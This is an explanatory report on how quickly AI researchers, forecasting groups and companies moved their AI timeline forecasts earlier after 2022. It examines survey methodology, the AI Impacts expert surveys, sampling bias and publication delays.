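# How fast institutions revised their AI timelines after 2022

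## What is an AI timeline, and how is a revision measured?

An AI timeline is a stated expectation of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a specified level of ability, such as being able to do every job that people are now paid to do. Research groups collect timelines by survey, forecasting websites gather them from the public, and a few small teams work on them full time. AI companies state them in essays, interviews and filings. Governments and textbook authors rarely give a year, but they plan and write with a rough date in mind.

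People act on these dates. A regulator who expects human-level AI around 2030 rather than 2060, for example, cannot leave the matter to a successor. Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems improved faster than most published timelines had allowed for, and many of the institutions that publish timelines moved their dates earlier, at very different speeds and by very different amounts. Comparing timelines takes care, because two can differ by decades for reasons unrelated to optimism about AI.

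### From a distribution to a date

Careful forecasters express a timeline as a probability distribution, with a little probability on each of many future years and perhaps some on "never". The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". Adding up the probabilities from the present through year t gives a rising curve, F(t), which is the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. The median date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%. Someone with a median of 2047 thinks that arrival by 2047 is as likely as arrival later or never, though they may think arrival in 2047 itself is quite unlikely.

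*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero today and can have a long tail, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For machines that outperform people at every task, the averaged curve crossed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A newspaper could have reported the same answers as "possible within four years" or "unlikely for two decades".

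Averaging researchers' probability curves can give a different median date from averaging their individual medians. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, while a colleague gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. Their average for 2040 is 50%, so the pair's median date is 2040, although the midpoint of their two medians is 2065. A group's median therefore depends on how sure its members are as well as on their individual medians, and it can shift when the confident members grow more confident, even if nobody's own median has changed.

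Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. The half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the half who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 17-year gap between the two results is larger than most revisions forecasters have made since 2022, so forecasts from two different years are only worth comparing if the question and its format stayed the same.

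Reporters have sometimes confused the median with the mode, the single most likely year. Distributions of this kind usually have a long right-hand tail, so the median is later than the mode. After the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, reported that the group had pushed back its dates. The group said the reporters had compared its old mode with new figures of another kind. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence when *AI 2027* came out, and of December 2030 in January 2026. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, his median moved later by about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027, the year in the scenario's title, would make the change look like three and a half years.

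### The choice of milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what event it refers to, because the events people mean by "timelines" could be years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of them: a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, or a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

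AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines the two survey milestones below, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder. A later forecast by the same group, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), defines the two research milestones.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
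| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed meaning; roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work |
| Weak AGI and strong AGI | Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, each with its own list of tests; the list for strong AGI is harder |
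| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two look almost like the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. For both events, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is the point. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

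Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not settle on a cause. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, despite the question's wording. All of these explanations would attribute the 69-year gap to how the questions were asked or interpreted. Comparing the HLMI date from one year with the FAOL date from the next would therefore suggest a huge loss of confidence where there had been none.

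AGI causes more trouble than either, because speakers define it differently. The AI Futures Project treats AGI as TED-AI in its records, but even there the milestone varies. Its history of Kokotajlo's medians runs from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020, which looks like a twenty-year revision within months of the release of GPT-3. But the 2050 figure is a guess at a median from his 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the 2030 figure is based on a remark about the "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. Kokotajlo very probably did shorten his timeline a great deal that year, but the exact size of the change cannot be determined.

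### The capability jumps

To say that an institution was slow, one needs to know when the evidence arrived. A capability jump is a model release or a result clearly ahead of what most forecasters expected at that date. Seven of them serve as starting points for counting:

- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few written examples, with no retraining.
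- Spring 2022: Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model that could explain jokes and work through problems of several steps. DeepMind's Chinchilla appeared at about the same time.
- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which did well on many school and professional examinations.
- Late 2024: OpenAI released o1 and then announced o3. These were "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a long chain of steps before answering.
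- Late 2025 and early 2026: coding agents, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, began to finish large jobs with little help.
- Autumn 2026: AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and then the Riemann hypothesis.

The seven differ in how much public attention they drew relative to the progress they showed. ChatGPT was a bigger jump in attention than in ability, since the model behind it was close to ones that OpenAI already sold to developers. Specialists therefore had less reason than newspaper readers to change their forecasts when it came out. Few outsiders noticed the advances of spring 2022, but these gave specialists more reason to revise. Eli Lifland, a forecaster now at the AI Futures Project, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one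 of general knowledge. He moved his median for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050.

The coding agents have no single release date, and their progress was uneven. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete at a set success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says its writer had expected the time horizon at 50% success to be about four times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's own set of tasks, but it turned out to be around twenty times longer. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, however, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's set. How large the jump seemed would depend on which kind of work an observer saw.

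The mathematical results are easier to date. The headline news of mid-2025, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls, was that AI systems could match the world's best high-school students. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems out of some 4,000 that OpenAI had posed to the model, with full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Two days after the announcement, the hosts of a mathematics blog gathered their colleagues' responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). One contributor, Tim Santens, had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models,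 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem of this rank, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The proof came after three years, though it may not strictly meet the survey's definition, which specified a machine working "without more input from humans", because Alpöge took part.

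### Date shift and remaining time

Two numbers describe a revision. The date shift is the number of calendar years by which the median date moves between two forecasts. The remaining time is the number of years from the day of a forecast to its median date. The 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey give a worked example:

| | Stated in 2022 | Stated in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, median date | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
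| HLMI, remaining time | 38 years | 24 years | 14 years less |
| FAOL, median date | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| FAOL, remaining time | 142 years | 93 years | 49 years less |

Take HLMI. The date shift is 13 years. Remaining time fell from 38 years to 24, a drop of 14, and one of those 14 years is only the passage of time: a researcher who learned nothing at all between the surveys would still have been a year closer to 2060. In general, for a median that moves earlier,

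fall in remaining time = date shift + years between the two forecasts.

The figures are approximate. AI Impacts originally published the 2022 median as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning. The surveys were also fourteen months apart, not twelve.

Date shifts alone can mislead when the dates lie at different distances, so it helps to measure how much each revision cut the remaining time. The researchers' date for FAOL moved nearly four times as far as their date for HLMI, but the proportional cuts were almost the same. The time remaining until HLMI was 24 years, instead of the 37 it would have been had the date not changed, a cut of 35%. For FAOL it was 93 years instead of 141, a cut of 34%. This measure also helps with short timelines, where date shifts look trivial. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late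 2029 to mid 2028. That shift of less than a year and a half removed somewhat more than a third of the time he had thought was left.

A forecaster who always says "ten years away" is predicting 2022 in 2012 and 2032 in 2022. The predicted date moves a year later each year, though the forecast sounds steady because the remaining time never changes. Kokotajlo instead kept his median for AGI at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. His date shift was therefore zero, and his remaining time fell by about two years only because time had passed.

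A forecaster whose median date always stays ten years away can be reasonable. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year, at about 6.7%, the median would always be ten years off, however long one had already waited. Forecasters with other probability curves should also move their dates slightly later when nothing happens. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and reaches 2028 without seeing the milestone. They have to rescale the remaining 90% to 100%, so the new median falls where the old curve stood at 55%, somewhat later than before. A date that stays fixed for years therefore reflects slightly good news about AI progress, and the shift in date alone is not enough to judge whether a forecaster has updated rationally.

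### Response lag and publication delay

The response lag is the time between a capability jump and the first revision that reflects it. Publication delay is the time between collecting forecasts, or drafting a text, and publishing it. AI Impacts closed its survey on 24 October 2023 and published the preprint in January 2024, a publication delay of about three months. The survey took place eleven months after ChatGPT and seven after GPT-4. The new median therefore reached readers about fourteen months after ChatGPT, and analysis and writing took up about a fifth of that time.

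Even the eleven months may overstate how long the researchers took to change their minds. They could have done so in December 2022, but nobody would have known until the next survey. A survey that runs every few years gives only an upper limit on how long its respondents took. A forecasting website gives a much closer estimate because people can change their forecasts on any day.

Small teams can revise their forecasts very quickly, but they don't always. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Its second-quarter update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out on 16 August, nearly seven weeks after the quarter ended. The group said other publications and changes to its model had delayed it. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI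 was speeding up research inside the company. Lifland and colleagues published their next revision five days later, on 10 November. They moved their forecasts sharply earlier and named METR's study as the biggest single reason.

The five-day lag is measured from the study, however, not from the acceleration that METR had spent months investigating. Mowshowitz complained that many of that week's revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for some time. He has a point, but forecasters without access had reason to be unsure how far to trust the companies' own descriptions. Even after an outside investigation, they could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had used its right to remove confidential material from the study.

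### Institutions, statements and beliefs

In this report, an institution is any body that publishes an expectation about AI under its own name and can revise it. These include companies, governments, forecasting websites and teams, expert panels, and textbook authors and publishers. A survey series also counts, although its respondents speak only for themselves, because the organisers publish one figure for the group and readers treat it as the field's opinion. A person counts when speaking for such a body, as a chief executive does, or when a team publishes each member's median separately.

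Only stated timelines can be checked, and a statement can come years after the belief behind it. Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded forecast of the years to 2026 and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI then hired him, he was not free to speculate fully in public while he worked there, and the sequel never came. He left in mid-2024, and *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about 28 months after his median had dropped to 2027. In November 2023 he had publicly given 2027 as his median for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, but a number mentioned in passing reaches fewer people than a detailed scenario.

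Companies' revisions are also hard to measure because their statements often lack a probability. Anthropic, for example, has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes the company's confidence in this prediction as unclear, because only some of its statements, such as those with the words "we expect", sounded like more than 50%. Such a prediction has no median, so computing a date shift from it requires guessing.

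Institutions do not always act when their forecasts change. A government can accept an earlier date and still need two years to pass a law, and a company can order computing hardware long before it names a date. In February 2024 Kokotajlo said he expected to need some money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach about 50% by then. Few institutions link their plans to a forecast so openly.

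Legal commitments can also make an institution cautious about what it says. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. METR's central estimate was that the historical pace had doubled, and its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that pace. Anthropic's statement and Cotra's conclusion are both consistent with that range.

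## How much did surveys of AI researchers change?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016, is the longest-running record of what AI researchers expect. Its questions have hardly changed, so differences between rounds probably reflect changes in opinion more than in wording. The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period, but it then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months.

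| Round | Respondents | Answers collected | First results | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2016 | 2017 | about a year |
| 2022 | 738 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 4 August 2022 | one day |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 4 January 2024 | ten weeks |
| 2024 | 1,580 | December 2024 | around September 2026 | about 21 months |

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wrote individually to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people in 2023, and paid those who took part. About 21% of those invited answered in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

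### How individual answers become one date

Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take before HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimate the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (the fixed-years format). Each person keeps the same format throughout the questionnaire. The fixed-years format has produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities format in every round for which AI Impacts has published the comparison.

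Either way, the respondent supplies three points. Grace and colleagues then look for the gamma curve that comes closest to them:

F(t) = γ(k, t/θ) / Γ(k)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it along the time axis. The top of the fraction, γ(k, x), is the integral of u^(k−1)·e^(−u) from 0 to x. The bottom is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so F rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose a researcher answers 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. With k = 1 the chance is the same every year, and a curve through the middle point gives 16%, 50% and 87.5%. A different k brings the first and last points closer to the researcher's answers, but two adjustable numbers can seldom match three answers exactly. The curve also has to approach 100%, so a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come can only express that doubt through very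 late dates.

The team then averages the curves to find the group's median date. In 2023 the HLMI date came from 1,714 respondents and the FAOL date from 774, because the team put most questions to random subsets of people to save time.

Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024) tested these steps by reanalysing the 2023 data. Replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones barely changed the group's curve, but replacing the mean with a median changed it a lot. If five researchers give HLMI by 2050 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 95%, the mean is 42% but the median is only 20%, because the median doesn't depend on how far the two highest answers are above the middle one. Adamczewski said he had very low confidence that the median was the better rule.

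The date 2047 therefore depends on the choice of averaging rule, and someone who had studied both rules could not settle which to use. Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves because Grace and colleagues applied the same rule each time, though a different rule might have given a shift of a different size.

### 2016 to 2022

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, median date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
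| FAOL, median date | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace (2022) posted the first results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* the day after the survey closed. She gave the HLMI median as 2059 and described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. She was counting the time remaining, which had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the median date moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts then corrected 2059 to 2060, which reduced the shift to one year.

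One year is a very small revision for the period. When the 2022 survey opened, GPT-3 was two years old, and PaLM and Chinchilla had appeared a few months before. In July 2022, while the survey was still open, Eli Lifland cut about ten years from his median timeline for transformative AI because of recent test results. The researchers surveyed had access to the same results, but many of them worked on other branches of AI and may not have followed large language models closely.

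Several of their other dates moved later. The FAOL median went from 2136 to 2164. Of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the later surveys. Among the four occupations, the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later than in 2016, but the date for AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation, moved earlier.

Some of this may be noise, because the 2016 round had only 352 respondents and each question went to a random subset of them. The field also grew quickly between 2016 and 2022, so many of the 2022 respondents were probably not yet publishing in 2016. But if researchers as a group had drawn strong conclusions from GPT-3, at least their HLMI date would probably have changed, and it didn't. This group took more than two years to respond to GPT-3.

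### 2022 to 2023

In October 2023 the medians for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations were earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the HLMI and FAOL changes using only the respondents given fixed probabilities. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed in about one in 10,000 samples for HLMI and one in 190 for FAOL.

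Respondents were asked in one of two formats. Even those given fixed years put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, sooner than the 37 years estimated in 2022 by both groups combined.

The median forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 20 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016, but the date for a 10% chance of FAOL was later, as Grace and colleagues noted in the preprint. Researchers in 2023 thus thought machines were less likely to be able to do every job soon than researchers in 2016 had, but more likely to be able to over the longer term. Part of the shift toward earlier FAOL dates between 2022 and 2023 was due to an unusually late figure in 2022.

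The cause of the change is hard to establish because so much happened between the two rounds. Grace and colleagues list ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first Claude models, along with two open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves towards regulation. Some of these were evidence about what AI could do, while others only made the question more prominent and might have led researchers to think carefully for the first time about something they had previously answered without much thought. Without rounds in between, the survey cannot separate the two influences.

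### Why narrow tasks moved by only one year

The 2023 questionnaire also covered 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it in less than a year. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the median date moved earlier by 1.0 year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This seems hard to reconcile with the 13-year shift for HLMI and the 48-year shift for FAOL, which are supposed to come only after machines have mastered all such tasks.

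Much of this difference reflects how far away the dates were. The date by which the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. That is only two years, compared with 13 for the HLMI median, but it cut the time remaining as of 2023 from six years to four. This one-third reduction is close to the reductions in the time remaining to the HLMI and FAOL medians. The researchers' timelines for general AI therefore shortened roughly in proportion, by about a third.

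The researchers expected the narrow tasks much sooner. In 2023 they gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If a task is six years away, cutting the wait by a third brings it forward by only two years. The average shift of one year is still smaller than a one-third cut would produce, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

The way AI Impacts collects the dates may account for some of the rest. To keep the rounds comparable, it retained every task from 2016, including some that AI could arguably already do by 2023, such as writing simple Python code from a description and examples. Respondents can't forecast a date in the past, and the fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey. A task that everyone expected within a year would therefore have had a median of about 2023 in the 2022 round and about 2024 in the 2023 round, even though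 nobody had become less confident. A handful of such tasks would pull the average shift towards zero.

Researchers may also have learned more about how general AI systems could be than about any single task. GPT-4 could write code, translate and answer questions without separate training for each. Someone who had expected every task to need its own years of work would have had good reason to move their forecast for AI doing every task much earlier, while leaving their forecast for folding laundry about the same. This explanation would fit the survey results, but AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they had changed their minds, and most of them had not taken part in the 2022 survey.

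The 48-year shift for FAOL calls for extra caution because modest changes in opinion, or in who happened to answer, can move the median by decades. The group's 2023 curve for FAOL reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, adding or subtracting five points moves the date by a decade. The curve for HLMI rose by about two points a year between 10% and 50%, so the same change moves its date by two and a half years.

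Adamczewski proposed pooling the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions instead of choosing between them, because he saw them as two ways of asking about nearly the same event. The pooled answers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He was moderately confident that pooling was an improvement, and very confident that any summary should show the range of responses. AI Impacts had taken a similar approach when it presented the 2023 results, fairly describing the change as a drop of one to five decades, but few people who quoted the survey gave both figures.

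Still, there is some reason to prefer the HLMI date to the FAOL date. The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it needs another twenty at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The calculation does not account for acceleration, though 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

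In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Mowshowitz objected that the HLMI answers contradict each other, and called HLMI "a very high bar" because it requires machines to do all tasks, including physical ones, both better and more cheaply. A researcher who expected AI to do most office work by 2030 could still answer 2047 if they thought physical work such as plumbing would take longer. As a group, respondents put HLMI 24 years away but put solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which is surely one of the tasks that people do, 27 years away. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. Still, a date that depends this much on the question is a poor guide to the actual year, and its movement over time is more useful.

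### Whether the sample explains the change

Invitations went to researchers who had published at two venues in 2022 and at six in 2023. If researchers at the four new venues expected HLMI sooner, the median would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. But the people publishing at NeurIPS also changed between 2022 and 2023, and newcomers drawn to the field by language models might well expect more from them. Ruling this out would require a panel that asks the same people the same question twice.

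A second objection is that people with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to answer. At a 15% response rate, the silent majority could hold quite different opinions. In the FAQ, Grace replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this kind: an analysis of 199 surveys suggested a rate of around 10% when the invitation list exceeds 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. That is true, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Her evidence about who answered carries more weight:

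- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known what the questions would be.
- Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it.
- Only 7.6% of the respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.
- People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. They expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than other respondents did, so their absence made the median slightly too late.

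The 7.6% figure puts a rough limit on the effect of enthusiasts. Even if all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them from the sample would lower the group's probability for that year from 50% to about 46%. Given the slope of the HLMI curve, that would move the median later by a few years, not 13. This calculation assumes that people with strong views admit to having thought a lot about the subject.

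The comparison between rounds depends on whether the bias changed. If the same sort of people answered in both years, self-selection would distort both medians in a similar way and leave the difference between them roughly intact. The 2022 data are weaker here because only 73% of those who started the survey finished it, and Grace's defence on this point relies on the 2023 figures. After ChatGPT, the subject was also in the news every day, which could have changed who opened the email. The response rate fell only from 17% to 15%, but the mix of people responding could still have changed.

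*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, and changing how researchers are invited to a survey could not remove this selection effect. It would make all of the survey's dates too early, yet the researchers surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 seem to have given dates that were too late for several tasks that AI has since mastered.

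The remaining objection is that respondents may have no settled opinion to report, since an answer can double when they are asked for probabilities instead of years. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They argue that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, and that informed people's guesses are better than unstated ones. Framing is less of a problem for measuring how much the forecasts changed, because AI Impacts used the same two formats in each round.

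### The 2024 round and its delay

AI Impacts collected its fourth set of answers in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, and published them around September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle indicates that forecasts moved earlier, so the 2023 revision outlasted the initial excitement about ChatGPT.

Not every date moved earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the 2024 median forecast for solving a famous open mathematics problem at about 2054, about four years later than the 2023 figure, though the two numbers may not come from the same calculation. An earlier headline forecast alongside later forecasts for some tasks would repeat what happened in 2023.

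The publication delay of about 21 months was longer than the fourteen months in which the HLMI date had moved by 13 years. The delay seems to have been unplanned. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for surveys more recent than the 2023 one, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Her FAQ still described them as "coming soon!" at the end of October 2025, and a reader later reminded her of those words. In the same FAQ, Grace explained that AI Impacts had not waited for a journal to publish the 2022 and 2023 results because survey results about AI are much more interesting sooner than later. The peer-reviewed paper on those rounds had just come out, two years after the second of them.

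In the meantime, people kept using the old figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still gave 2047 as the date by which researchers expected HLMI. Researchers had given the answers behind that date two and a half years earlier, before o1, o3 and the coding agents existed. Readers of the review could easily have concluded that the field still expected HLMI in 2047, although AI Impacts had held newer answers for sixteen months.

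Even the new results were out of date when they were published. The respondents had seen o1 and perhaps the first reports about o3, but none of the coding agents of late 2025. Within weeks of publication, OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. When AI Impacts began the series, a delay of a year hardly mattered, because researchers expected HLMI in 45 years and their views were barely changing. Since 2022 their views have changed too quickly for a survey published after such a delay to describe what they currently think.

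### Surveys without a comparable date

Other surveys of researchers since 2024 have mostly covered topics other than dates. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that runs one of the six venues, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

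The question was about a method, so this result does not show that respondents rejected short timelines. A researcher could think that current approaches will fall short and still expect AGI by 2035, if they expect someone to find a better approach by then. The meaning of "current approaches" was also shifting at the time. OpenAI had built o1 and o3 by adding a new kind of training to a large language model, and respondents could reasonably disagree on whether this was scaling or a departure from it. AAAI asked the question only once, so the answers cannot show whether researchers revised their views.

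Interviews show more clearly where researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but they disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The AI Impacts surveys find participants through their publications, and companies don't publish much of their most advanced work, so researchers who work on the strongest models may be underrepresented among conference authors. If those researchers also have shorter timelines, the surveys' medians would be later than those of the people with the most direct evidence.

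*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026), a survey from October 2026, supports the second part of that suspicion, though its sample was not made up of researchers. It found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People who join an AI company probably believed in rapid progress before they arrived, so inside knowledge can explain only part of the difference. The questions also described less capable AI than HLMI, so the results can't be compared directly with 2047.

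*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a policy opinion that people with very different timelines could share. The most recent answers in the AI Impacts series are still from December 2024, before coding agents could finish large jobs.

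## Did the same people change their minds?

The AI Impacts survey cannot show whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers replied. Suppose cautious researchers give human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2045, confident ones give it 70%, and 100 people answer each survey. If 70 of the first group of respondents are cautious, the average estimate is 42%. If only 40 of the next group are, the average is 54%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A larger sample would reduce random variation but still would not distinguish between the two explanations.

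A matched panel, in which the same people answer the same question on two dates, avoids the problem. It also shows changes that an average hides, such as forty people raising their forecasts while forty others lower them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a panel may also help identify which experts respond best to new evidence. Panels have weaknesses too. Members drop out, those who stay get practice at forecasting, and anyone may give a slightly different answer on a different day.

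Panels that survey the same experts repeatedly are rare. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found only one earlier group of AI experts whose answers had been compared over time. These experts had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and a later one, both before ChatGPT was released. Delphi studies also return to the same people, who revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. But these studies aim for agreement, so the changes may mostly show how far the participants persuaded one another.

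### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning. Because the accuracy of long-range forecasts couldn't be checked for decades, the organisers scored them by how well participants predicted other skilled forecasters' answers.

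Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. One question asked when a single AI system would do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

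The superforecasters' median date for this "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks, though the nine who worked on AI also had a median of 2046.

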